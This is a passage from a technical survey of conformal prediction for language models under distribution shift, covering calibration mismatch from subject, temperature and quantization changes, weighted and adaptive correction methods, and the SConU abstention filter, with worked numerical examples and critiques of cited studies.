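*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls the absolute difference at q the coverage gap. The right-hand side is the Kolmogorov distance between the two score distributions. The paper deals with numerical predictions, but this step applies to any score and any cause of shift. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also points out that every type of shift affects the guarantee through the distribution of scores.

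Suppose a team calibrates on history questions and deploys on physics questions. The table gives the share of correct answers with a LAC score at or below each value.

| Score v | History | Physics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| 0.40 | 62% | 42% | 20 points |
| 0.60 | 78% | 52% | 26 points |
| **0.80** | **90%** | **65%** | **25 points** |
| 0.90 | 96% | 78% | 18 points |
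| 0.95 | 99% | 90% | 9 points |

At α = 0.1, the history threshold is 0.80, so the prediction set keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. The model gives 35 per cent of the correct physics answers a lower probability than that, so coverage drops to 65 per cent. This 25-point loss is just under the largest difference in the table, 26 points. To restore 90 per cent coverage, the team would need a threshold of 0.95, which keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.05.

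The loss of coverage also depends on α. With α = 0.01, the threshold would be 0.95 and the loss only 9 points. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore adds up the gap over all values of α to measure the average mismatch. A team that went the other way, calibrating on physics and deploying on history, would have 99 per cent coverage but unnecessarily large sets.

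Other bounds compare the distributions of the questions and answers themselves, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *C-GRPO* (2026) includes a bound under which coverage falls by at most this distance. History and physics questions hardly overlap, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the bound would allow coverage to fall to zero. The actual loss can be much smaller. In *C-GRPO*, a model trained and calibrated on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, kept its coverage well above the bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Xu and colleagues add that total variation distance does not reflect where two score distributions differ. For example, if physics answers that score below 0.80 got different scores that were still below 0.80, coverage at that threshold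 would not change.

Computing F_dep requires the correct answers to deployment questions, so a team without them can only estimate its coverage gap or make assumptions about it.

### A stable score and a good ranking

Coverage after a shift depends on whether the scores of correct answers keep the same distribution. The scores of wrong answers affect only the size of the prediction set. A useful score therefore has to be stable for correct answers and rank them above wrong ones, but a score can have one of these properties without the other.

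A random number is a stable score because its distribution for correct answers is the same in every subject. A threshold calibrated on one subject therefore keeps its coverage in the others. But random scores don't separate correct options from incorrect ones, so the prediction sets are large.

Temperature can produce the opposite result. Suppose the model's raw values for four options are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows their probabilities at two temperatures.

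| Option | Temperature 2 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.455 | 0.865 |
| B | 0.276 | 0.117 |
| C | 0.167 | 0.016 |
| D | 0.102 | 0.002 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but with a LAC threshold of 0.80, the set contains A and B at temperature 2 and only A at temperature 0.5. If B is correct, lowering the temperature removes the correct answer from the set. If A is correct, lowering the temperature reduces its score from 0.545 to 0.135, which makes coverage more likely. A lower temperature can therefore raise coverage on questions where the model's first choice is usually right and reduce it where the correct answer often comes second or third.

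*Beyond Surface Statistics* argues for Layerwise CP mainly on the grounds that it ranks answers better. Wang and colleagues point out that probabilities, entropies and answer frequencies depend only on the model's final output distribution, which may have lost distinctions present in earlier layers. Better ranking alone would not stop the scores of correct answers from changing after a shift, so an experiment under shift has to compare miscoverage as well as set size.

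### Why the scores move

In *SConU*, Wang and colleagues describe a model that is good at health questions and poor at mathematics. Its correct answers get lower nonconformity scores in health than in mathematics, so a threshold calibrated on health questions is too low for mathematics. They expect a smaller difference for a powerful model that knows both subjects thoroughly.

LAC scores can shift in this way even when the model's probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty. If the model has no information about a subject and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, every option, including the correct one, scores 0.75. A threshold of 0.60 set on an easier subject would then exclude all four.

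The randomised APS score handles this case better. If the model's probabilities match the true chances of each option being correct, the score of the correct answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds for both easy and hard questions, so the threshold transfers between subjects. Overconfidence breaks this property. Suppose the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.90 on every question in an unfamiliar subject but is right only half the time. When it is wrong, the correct answer has an APS score above 0.90 and a LAC score of at least 0.90, because its probability is at most 0.10.

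The frequency score fails when the model repeats the same mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, with the same meaning, in every sample. The test uses the greedy-decoded answer and 15 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. The wrong answer then has a frequency of 1 and a nonconformity score of zero, so it enters the set at any threshold. The correct answer is missing from the pool, so if 20 per cent of deployment questions are like this, the sampling floor in deployment is at least 20 per cent, whatever it was at calibration.

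The frequency score also changes if the program splits correct answers into separate groups more often at deployment than at calibration. Longer explanations are harder to group than short names because they can express one idea in many ways. If seven correct responses out of ten are split into groups of three, two and two, the best admissible answer has a frequency of 0.3 instead of 0.7. With ten samples, frequencies change in steps of 0.1, so a single misplaced response can move an answer across the threshold.

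Finally, the operator may change how the model runs. A new temperature changes the probabilities, as in the table above, and for sampled answers it also changes which answers appear in the pool. A new prompt can change both. Kumar and colleagues note that language models are very sensitive to the exact prompt, and they average the probabilities from ten prompts with different example questions to reduce this variation. Another common change is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The rounding alters both the output probabilities and the hidden states, so a score computed from the hidden states may change too.

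### An early test across subjects

Kumar and colleagues measured how conformal prediction is affected when the subject changes between calibration and testing. They used LLaMA-13B, an open model from 2023, and 16 MMLU subjects from computer science, medicine and business, with the LAC score and a coverage target of 90 per cent. They first calibrated and tested within each subject, randomly splitting its questions in half 100 times, and then calibrated on one subject and tested on another.

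When the calibration and test questions came from the same subject, coverage stayed close to the target. The average prediction set contained from 2.4 of the four options in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic, so the model was uncertain about most questions. When the questions came from different subjects, coverage was far from the target for some pairs of subjects. For example, with a threshold calibrated on high-school computer science, the sets included the correct answer for only about 83 per cent of business-ethics questions. Coverage was closer to the target when the subjects had similar content and accuracy, such as clinical knowledge, anatomy and high-school biology.

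The example of 83 per cent is weak evidence by itself. Each subject had at least 100 questions. With 100 for calibration and 100 for testing, coverage varies by chance with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, and 16 subjects form 240 ordered pairs. A shortfall of seven points in one pair would not be surprising even without any shift. The two subjects also differed little in difficulty, since their sets averaged 3.2 and 3.4 options when calibrated separately.

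Kumar and colleagues suggest that the smaller deviations may reflect reasonably accurate probabilities. On average, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy ranged from 1 per cent in high-school biology to 7 per cent in marketing. For most subjects, the gap was much larger at particular confidence levels. The test covers only one model and one benchmark. Later experiments with *SConU* found clear violations between disciplines in MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark.

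### Changing only the inference settings

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the questions, prompt and trained model fixed and changed only how the model ran. It combined three numerical formats (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit nf4) with four temperatures (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0), for 12 configurations.

The audit covered eight open models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen2.5, a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. The four benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 classes) and MobileActions (choosing actions on a phone). Each benchmark has a fixed list of possible answers, so no sampling was needed. For each candidate answer, the program averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens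 at the chosen temperature, then converted the averages into probabilities that add up to 1. The main score was LAC, with a target of 0.90.

For the main comparison, Doula and Mühlhäuser deployed each model in the 4-bit format at a temperature of 0.5. They calibrated it once in that configuration and once in each of the 11 others. The table gives coverage averaged over the eight models. "Mismatched mean" is the average over the 11 other calibrations, and "mismatched worst" uses each model's lowest coverage among those 11.

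| Benchmark | Matched | Mismatched mean | Mismatched worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, a user who expected one miss in ten would have had more than one in three on average, and almost one in two in the worst case. All eight models fell far below the 90% coverage target, and the distilled DeepSeek model had the lowest worst-case coverage, at 0.443. Chance can't explain losses of this size, because each of the three runs used 2,500 calibration questions and 8,000 test questions.

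The failure was not visible in the prediction sets, which became smaller. On MMLU-Pro, the average set contained 7.1 options with matched calibration, 4.0 with mismatched calibration and 2.6 in the worst case. A user who saw only the sets would probably have concluded that the model had become more certain.

Calibrating at a higher temperature than the one used in deployment can make the threshold too strict. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities of ten options are close together, so few correct answers have a very low probability and the threshold can exclude very unlikely options. At 0.5, the model concentrates probability on its top choices. On a hard benchmark these are often wrong, so many correct answers fall below the threshold set at 2.

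The same mechanism can produce overcoverage when the first choice is nearly always right. For Qwen2.5-7B in the main comparison, mismatched calibration gave a mean coverage of 0.946 on DBpedia-14 and 0.939 on MobileActions. On MobileActions, even the worst mismatch gave 0.911. The extra coverage added little to the size of the sets, which still contained just under one answer on average.

Qwen2.5-7B also had the most extreme failure when Doula and Mühlhäuser varied the deployment temperature. On DBpedia-14, they kept the 4-bit format and averaged the results over deployment at all four temperatures. Matched coverage was 0.902, but mismatched coverage averaged 0.567 and was 0.220 in the worst case. Worst-case coverage at temperature 0.5 was 0.881, so an average of 0.220 over four temperatures implies practically zero coverage at the other three. The average set size follows the same pattern,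 so the sets at those three temperatures were almost always empty. A threshold from a low temperature would have this effect because it requires near-certainty, which even a correct first choice does not reach at higher temperatures.

Across all eight models, the losses on MMLU-Pro were smaller when averaged over deployment temperatures, with a mismatched mean of 0.842 and a worst case of 0.719. The figure of 0.639 therefore describes a particularly sensitive configuration. It also depends on the chosen range of temperatures, and a change from 1.0 to 0.9 would presumably have a much smaller effect.

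Quantization's share of the loss is harder to determine. In another comparison, Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed the deployment temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three formats. The results on MMLU-Pro hardly changed, at 0.648 for the mean and 0.520 for the worst case. They conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause the problem on their own. However, they define the mismatched figures as averages over calibration in all 11 other configurations, nine of which have a different temperature. The averages show that the loss does not depend on the 4-bit format in particular, but they cannot show how much loss a change of format alone would cause.

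Replacing LAC with APS did not solve the problem. On CommonsenseQA with matched calibration, APS coverage averaged 0.983 over the eight models, well above the target, and its sets contained an average of 3.7 of the five options, compared with 2.0 for LAC. With mismatched calibration, APS coverage fell to 0.888 on average and 0.822 in the worst case. Both figures are higher than LAC's, but the drop from matched calibration was slightly larger for APS than for LAC.

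Doula and Mühlhäuser acknowledge that they have no theory to predict which changes reduce coverage, and they found no simple way to order configurations from harmless to harmful. They did not test free-form answers or changes to the prompt.

### Two conservative remedies

If the operator knows the deployment configuration, matched calibration is enough. They can rerun the model on the calibration questions in the new configuration and compute a new threshold, without collecting new labels. The audit's remedies are for cases where the configuration may change without any signal to the conformal procedure.

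The simpler remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each configuration and always use the highest. Raising a threshold can only add answers to a set, so coverage is at least 1 − α in each configuration in the list. A single threshold computed from the pooled scores of all configurations guarantees coverage only on average, and only when deployment uses the configurations in the same proportions as calibration. In the main comparison on MMLU-Pro, pooled calibration gave coverage of 0.686.

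The second remedy estimates the current configuration. For a new question, it counts how many options each of the 12 thresholds would keep. A classifier uses these 12 counts to predict the configuration, and a conformal step turns the prediction into a set of plausible configurations. The final threshold is the highest of the thresholds for the configurations in this set. The correct answer can be left out only if the true configuration is missing from the set or its own threshold excludes the answer. Doula and Mühlhäuser allow a probability of 0.05 for each, so overall coverage is at least 0.90. This guarantee holds on average over configurations, not for each one separately.

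Averaged over the eight models, both remedies restored coverage on MMLU-Pro. The first two result columns are for deployment in the 4-bit format at temperature 0.5, and the last two are averages over all four temperatures.

| Method | Coverage at 0.5 | Set size at 0.5 | Coverage, all temperatures | Set size, all temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched calibration | 0.90 | 7.1 | 0.90 | 7.1 |
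| Highest threshold | 0.92 | 7.5 | 0.98 | 8.9 |
| Inferred configuration | 0.97 | 8.6 | 0.99 | 9.2 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the highest threshold seems to add few options to the sets because it is often close to the one this configuration needs. At higher temperatures, it admits nearly every option. For two of the Qwen models, the inferred-configuration method reached coverage of 1.000 with about 9.5 options per set, which is apparently every option in the benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, the highest threshold almost doubled the average set size over all temperatures, from 2.0 to 3.8 of the five options.

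Inferring the configuration gave larger sets than taking the highest threshold, partly because it divides the permitted error between two steps, so each step has to be stricter. Both guarantees also require calibration data from every configuration that may occur, so neither covers a temperature outside the list or a new subject, for which a team may have no labelled questions.

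## Correcting the conformal procedure for the shift

When users start asking about a new subject, a team soon has many of their questions but few of the correct answers. Several methods keep the same score and adjust the threshold, using the unlabelled questions or later feedback. They make different assumptions about the shift and preserve different parts of the original guarantee.

### Weighting questions that have become more common

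Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, deal with a change in the mix of questions. They assume that each question keeps the same distribution of correct answers, which is the meaning of covariate shift. The density ratio w(x) says how many times more likely question x is at deployment than at calibration. For a new question x, calibration question i receives the weight

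p_i = w(x_i) / [w(x_1) + … + w(x_N) + w(x)].

The new question's weight has w(x) in the numerator and is assigned to a score of infinity, because the question's true score is unknown. The threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of the weights reaches 1 − α. If every ratio equals 1, each weight is 1/(N+1) and the rule gives the ordinary threshold.

Suppose there are five calibration questions, three on history and two on physics, from a population that is 60 per cent history and 40 per cent physics. At deployment, the shares are 20 and 80 per cent, with the same kinds of question within each subject. The ratio of deployment share to calibration share is then 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for history and 0.8/0.4 = 2 for physics. For a new physics question, the ratios of all six questions add up to 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2 = 7.

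| Score | Question | Ratio w | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | history | 1/3 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 0.25 | history | 1/3 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 0.40 | physics | 2 | 0.286 | 0.381 |
| 0.55 | history | 1/3 | 0.048 | 0.429 |
| 0.85 | physics | 2 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| ∞ | new question | 2 | 0.286 | 1.000 |

We use α = 0.4 because five questions are too few for a low risk level. The ordinary threshold is the fourth smallest score, 0.55. With weighting, the threshold rises to 0.85, the score at which the cumulative weight first reaches 0.6, so the weighted set includes more options. At α = 0.25, the finite scores have a total weight below the required 0.75, so the set includes every option. For a new history question, the threshold at α = 0.25 would be 0.85, because the question's smaller ratio puts less weight on infinity.

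The proof adapts the ranking argument. If we list all N+1 questions with their correct answers but don't show which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability. Under covariate shift, the probability that question i is the new one is proportional to w(x_i), which gives the weights above. The new score therefore falls at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α, for any score and any N. Coverage has no useful upper limit without further conditions, because a single question can have a large weight.

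In question answering, the assumption about answers is often reasonable, since the text of a question usually determines what is correct. It fails for questions such as who holds an office, if the holder changes after calibration. The method also requires the calibration set to include every kind of question that occurs at deployment, and this requirement fails more often. A team that calibrated only on history questions can't get a threshold for physics by reweighting, because the ratio for physics would have zero in its denominator. The method also doesn't help when the operator changes the temperature, because the questions stay the same, so every ratio is 1 and the threshold doesn't change.

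The true ratios are rarely known. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell deployment questions from calibration questions. If the classifier gives question x a probability g(x) of coming from deployment, then g(x)/(1 − g(x)) is proportional to the ratio, and the unknown constant cancels out of the weights. Training the classifier doesn't require knowing the correct answers to the questions.

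They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a target coverage of 90 per cent. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary split conformal prediction had an average coverage of 90.2 per cent without a shift and 82.2 per cent with an artificial one. Using the true ratios raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8 per cent, and using ratios from either of two classifiers raised it to 91.0 per cent.

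Coverage varied more between splits after weighting. A common formula for the effective number of calibration examples is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 3 for the five questions in the table. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method without a shift on samples reduced to this size, coverage varied about as much as it had with weighting.

The theorem requires the true ratios, so estimated ones give only approximate coverage. Estimating them is also much easier with five input variables than it would be with text.

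### Fixed weights and a limit on the loss

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, make no assumption about how calibration and deployment differ. The user gives each calibration question a weight w_i between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, and the new question has a weight of 1. The threshold is again a weighted quantile. The guarantee becomes

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i).

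Here d_i is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of all N+1 scores before and after swapping the new score with the i-th calibration score. If the questions are independent, d_i is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the distributions of those two scores.

Suppose a team has 900 labelled history questions and 100 labelled physics questions, and deploys on physics. Let t be 0.3 for history and 0 for physics, so d_i is at most 0.51 for each history question. With equal weights, the bound allows a loss of 900 × 0.51/1,001, or 46 percentage points. If the team lowers the history weights to 0.01, the permitted loss drops to 9 × 0.51/110, or about 4 points. A history weight of zero would remove the loss but leave only 100 questions to set the threshold.

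This does not help a team that has only history questions. If every d_i equals d and the weights sum to W, the permitted loss is dW/(1 + W). A finite threshold requires W/(1 + W) to be at least 1 − α. At α = 0.1, the permitted loss is therefore at least 0.9d unless the set contains every option. Barber and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a distribution unlike the calibration data.

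The bound is more useful when questions change over time and labels keep arriving. If each question has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, and the subject changed abruptly k questions ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most 0.99^k. This bound is 37 percentage points after 100 new labelled questions and 5 after 300.

Barber and colleagues tested these weights with full conformal prediction on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. The weights raised coverage from 85.2 to 89.0 per cent and widened the average prediction interval by about 7 per cent. After they shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, coverage was 89.9 per cent without weights and 90.8 per cent with them. Fixed weights keep the full guarantee on exchangeable data because every d_i is then zero. Estimated density ratios don't have this guarantee, since estimation errors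 can make the weights unequal even when the distribution hasn't shifted.

### Changing the risk level after each error

If the correct answers arrive after the predictions, the procedure can respond to its own errors. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, uses a working risk level α_t for question t and updates it by

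α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

The error err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. A success raises the level by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T questions,

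average error − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

For multiple choice, the working level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When it is zero or less, the set contains every option, so the next question can't be a miss and the level rises. When it is 1 or more, the set is empty, so the next question must be a miss and the level falls. If the level starts at 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the average error after T questions is therefore within 91/T of the target, or 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 0.91 points after 10,000. The argument does not use exchangeability, so it holds however the questions change.

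This correction controls only the average error rate over time. A method that returned every option for nine questions and nothing for the tenth would also average 10 per cent error. For open questions, the error rate still can't fall below the share of questions whose sampled pool contains no correct answer. If that share exceeds α, the working level keeps falling and the error rate stays above α.

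The need for feedback is the larger practical limitation. A system that writes code can run tests after each answer, but a person who asks a medical question seldom reports the correct answer. The user must also choose γ. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the original theory suggests making γ proportional to how much the ideal working level varies over time, which the user does not know in advance. The procedure adapts slowly if γ is small, and the set sizes fluctuate if it is large.

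### Weights from the meaning of the prompts

For text, an estimated density ratio can put so much weight on the new question that the threshold becomes infinite. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DS-CP, which changes the weighted method to avoid this. DS-CP needs labelled calibration questions and a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject.

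A separate encoder turns each question into a list of 384 numbers. A classifier is trained to distinguish the calibration questions' lists from those of the new subject's questions, and its odds give each calibration question a weight ŵ_i, as in the aircraft-noise experiment. Calibration questions that resemble the new subject's questions get larger weights. DS-CP replaces the new question's own weight with a constant λ, normally the largest calibration weight, so the same threshold applies to the whole batch.

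Suppose that 500 calibration questions each have a weight of 0.1 and the new question has a weight of 10. The ordinary weighted method puts 10/60, or 17 per cent, of the weight on infinity. This exceeds α = 0.1, so the set must contain every option. With λ = 0.1, the share falls to 0.2 per cent and the threshold is finite. But the infinite threshold reflected a shortage of similar calibration questions, and removing it gives up the exact guarantee.

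What remains is a bound like that of Barber and colleagues, extended to weights that depend on the questions. Let π_i = ŵ_i/(Σŵ_j + λ), and let S be the list of all N+1 scores and Sⁱ the same list with the i-th and new scores swapped. If λ is at least as large as every calibration weight, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ E[π_i · TV(Sⁱ, S)].

TV is the total variation distance, computed conditionally on the weights. Under further independence and smoothness assumptions, the loss is at most 2L times the weighted average distance between calibration and new questions in the encoder's space. L describes how quickly the distribution of scores changes across that space. If two questions have similar meanings but the model can answer only one correctly, L is large, so the bound is weak. A team can't calculate the bound without labels from the new subject.

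Lin and colleagues also bound the weight on infinity between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective number of calibration questions. At α = 0.1, the threshold is therefore infinite if n_eff is below 9 and finite if it is at least 81. Between these values, whether the threshold is finite depends on how unequal the weights are.

Their experiments used 17 subjects from a version of MMLU with six options per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs, using 16 open models, the LAC score and a coverage target of 90 per cent. Under the ordinary method, every model had pairs with coverage well below the target, and for several models the median coverage was also below it. DS-CP raised the median for all 16 models and left fewer pairs below the target. It also produced larger sets, an increase that Lin and colleagues describe as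 modest. They report coverage and set sizes only in charts.

They also ask whether DS-CP corrects for the shift or simply enlarges every set. As evidence of correction, they report that coverage rose most where the ordinary method had failed most and hardly changed where it had succeeded. A uniform enlargement could produce a similar pattern, because a pair with 97 per cent coverage can gain at most three points, while a pair with 70 per cent can gain thirty. Comparing DS-CP with the ordinary method at an α low enough to give sets of the same size would separate the two explanations. The results were similar with three encoders, three classifiers and the APS score, so the gain does not depend on any one of these components.

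### Neighbours in the model's hidden states

DS-CP measures similarity with a separate encoder, but the language model's own hidden states can be used instead. In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) store hidden states from held-out text, each with the nonconformity score of the token that followed. At each generation step, they find the K stored states closest to the current one and give a neighbour at distance D the weight exp(−D²/τ), where τ is a scale parameter, not the sampling temperature. The weighted scores determine the threshold for a prediction set, and the model samples its next token from that set.

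A neighbour at distance zero has a weight of 1, and one with D² = 2τ has a weight of about 0.14. The current state also has a weight of 1, so at α = 0.1 the threshold is finite only if the neighbour weights add up to at least 9. If the text is unlike anything in the store, the sum is too small and the prediction set contains the whole vocabulary.

The hidden states affect only the weights, and the score still comes from the output probabilities. Results from this method therefore can't show whether a score from the layers would rank answers better than one from the output probabilities. Its sets also contain single tokens, so covering the right token at 90 per cent of steps does not mean covering 90 per cent of answers. Lin and colleagues object that the weights come from a rule of thumb and that the method has no coverage guarantee of its own.

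### Refusing unusual questions

SConU keeps the ordinary threshold and refuses questions that look unlike the calibration set. Wang and colleagues measure a question's uncertainty u by the entropy of the model's answers, using option probabilities in some experiments and sampled frequencies in others. The first p-value compares the new question with the calibration questions:

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with u_i ≥ u) / (N + 1).

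A low p-value means few calibration questions were as uncertain as the new one. The program refuses when p is at or below a significance level δ, which Wang and colleagues set equal to α.

SConU-Pro uses a second p-value, p′, that counts a calibration question only if its prediction set succeeded. To check this, the program builds that set using all the other calibration questions. For example, if N = 99, α = δ = 0.28, and 40 calibration questions are at least as uncertain as the new one but only 25 of those had successful sets, then p = 0.41 and p′ = 0.26. SConU therefore answers the question, while SConU-Pro refuses it.

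The second count can never exceed the first, so SConU-Pro refuses every question that SConU refuses, and possibly more. A valid p-value falls at or below δ with probability at most δ when the questions are exchangeable. Wang and colleagues' proof that p′ is valid wrongly treats the second count as equally likely to take every value from 0 to N, even though the count excludes unsuccessful calibration questions. If these questions were equally common at every level of uncertainty, SConU-Pro at α = δ = 0.28 would refuse about 39 per cent (0.28/0.72) of exchangeable questions.

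The main test used LLaMA-3.1-8B on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, with a miscoverage limit of α = 0.28. With psychology as the calibration subject, miscoverage on mathematics was 0.83. After SConU filtered the test questions, it fell to 0.15, and miscoverage on the other subjects stayed within the limit. With some other calibration subjects, miscoverage still slightly exceeded the limit under SConU, but not under SConU-Pro. When the calibration and test subjects were the same, Wang and colleagues entered α by hand instead of measuring the miscoverage.

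*SConU* doesn't report in its text or tables how many questions the filter refused, but a minimum can be calculated from its two miscoverage rates. Before filtering, about 17 per cent of the 500 mathematics questions, or 85, had a successful set. The filter refuses test questions without changing the threshold, so it can't create new successes. If at least 85 per cent of the remaining questions had successful sets, at most 100 questions remained. The filter therefore refused at least 400 questions, assuming that both rates come from the same score and threshold.

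The same calculation applies to Qwen2.5-32B calibrated on biology. Miscoverage on chemistry was 0.56 at α = 0.2, so reducing it to 0.2 by refusal alone meant refusing at least 45 per cent of the questions. SConU-Pro seems to be even stricter. With calibration on psychology or biology, its sets for LLaMA-3.1-8B contained exactly one answer for every question it didn't refuse, and most test subjects had no misses. An 8-billion-parameter model doesn't answer a whole MMLU-Pro subject correctly, so SConU-Pro must have refused all but the easy questions.

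Before filtering, the average set for several subjects contained less than one answer, so many sets were empty and refusing those questions took no answers away from the user. But a low miscoverage rate after filtering applies only to the remaining questions, so any comparison with SConU-Pro as a baseline should also report how many questions the filter kept.

The single-subject results also suggest that the filter refused far fewer questions than its stated rule implies. With δ = 0.5, it should refuse roughly half of the questions, the more uncertain ones. Under the LAC score used for these results, those questions should account for most of the misses, so miscoverage should drop sharply. But for Qwen-2-7B on health questions at α = 0.5, mean miscoverage fell only from 0.5004 without the filter to 0.4937 with it.

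### Coverage among the questions that remain

Filtering only the test questions breaks exchangeability, because the remaining test questions are the less uncertain ones while the calibration set still contains questions at every level of uncertainty. Coverage among the answered questions is selection-conditional, meaning that it is coverage given that a rule has selected the question, and the ordinary theorem does not guarantee it.

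If at most a share α of all questions are misses and SConU answers at least a share 1 − δ, miscoverage among the answered questions is at most α/(1 − δ). At α = δ = 0.28, this limit is 39 per cent instead of 28. Filtering will usually reduce miscoverage, because uncertain questions tend to have high nonconformity scores. But it can increase miscoverage when the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples for many questions, because those questions have zero entropy and pass the filter.

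Applying the rule to both the calibration questions and the new one corrects for the shift if the questions are exchangeable. The program ranks all of them together by uncertainty, sets aside the most uncertain share δ, and computes the threshold from the remaining calibration questions. If the new question remains, its score is equally likely to take any rank in that group, so coverage among answered questions is at least 1 − α. The threshold is less precise because it is computed from fewer calibration questions.

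Under a real change of subject, this repair also assumes that mathematics and psychology questions with the same entropy have the same distribution of scores. If this held, entropy would contain all the information needed to correct for the shift. A team could estimate a density ratio for entropy alone and use the weighted threshold, without refusing the questions that have similar counterparts in the calibration set. The assumption may fail because, as Wang and colleagues note, two questions can have equally spread-out samples when nearly all the samples are wrong for one and most are right for the other.

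### Using a better score in a corrected procedure

A corrected procedure can use any score, including one computed from hidden states. The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues applies as long as the same fixed model and settings produce the score at calibration and deployment. DS-CP also accepts any nonconformity score, though Lin and colleagues tested only LAC and APS.

The loss bound shows how the two changes would combine. The procedure determines the weight of each calibration question, and the choice of score determines the distance between the score distributions. In the earlier example with 900 history and 100 physics questions, this distance was 0.3. The table adds a hypothetical score that responds less to the change of subject, with a distance of 0.1.

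| Distance between history and physics scores | Largest loss, equal weights | Largest loss, history weighted at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46 points | 4.2 points |
| 0.1 | 17 points | 1.6 points |

These are upper limits, and the more stable score would still have to rank answers well to keep the sets small.

An experiment could measure coverage and set sizes for the same four cells, using an output-level score and an internal score on the same shifted questions. The internal representation could be used both to compute the score and to find similar calibration questions for the weights. Layerwise CP uses equal weights, so any advantage it has under shift must come from the score.

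## Measuring information layer by layer

A language model usually gives a sensible answer a much higher probability after reading the question than without it. Layerwise CP treats the size of this increase as evidence for the answer and measures it at every layer, not just at the output. The total over the layers is the answer's layer-wise information (LI). The definition of LI combines a theory of what a limited predictor can learn from its input with a method for reading token probabilities from hidden states.

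### Information that a model can use

In standard information theory, the mutual information of X and Y measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, assuming unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to illustrate the problem with this assumption. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but a reader who can't decrypt them learns nothing about those plans.

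The theory therefore restricts the predictor to a family V of models. The entropy of Y relative to V is the lowest average log-loss that any model f in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min E[−log f[x](y)], taken over the models f in V.

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the model gets no input. The usable information from X to Y is the difference,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose a question has four options that are equally likely to be correct. Without the question, the best possible average log-loss is ln 4 = 1.39. If the best model in the family averages 0.50 when given the question, the usable information is 1.39 − 0.50 = 0.89 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

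Usable information is never negative if the model family V satisfies optional ignorance, which means that any prediction a model in V makes from an input can also be made by some model in V that ignores the input. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a smaller family, it depends on the direction of prediction, because predicting Y from X can be easy when predicting X from Y is hard. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that a representation can contain a lot of information about Y but little usable information if it encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form.

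Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does, although it can't increase mutual information. This is a reason to measure usable information at each layer of a language model. The model computes its hidden states from the question, so they can't have more mutual information with the answer than the question has. But one layer can put that information into a form that a simple predictor can use, and a later layer can make it harder to use.

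### Information about a single answer

Usable information is an average over a dataset, while a conformal score needs a value for each answer. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a pointwise version:

PVI(x → y) = log g′[x](y) − log g[∅](y).

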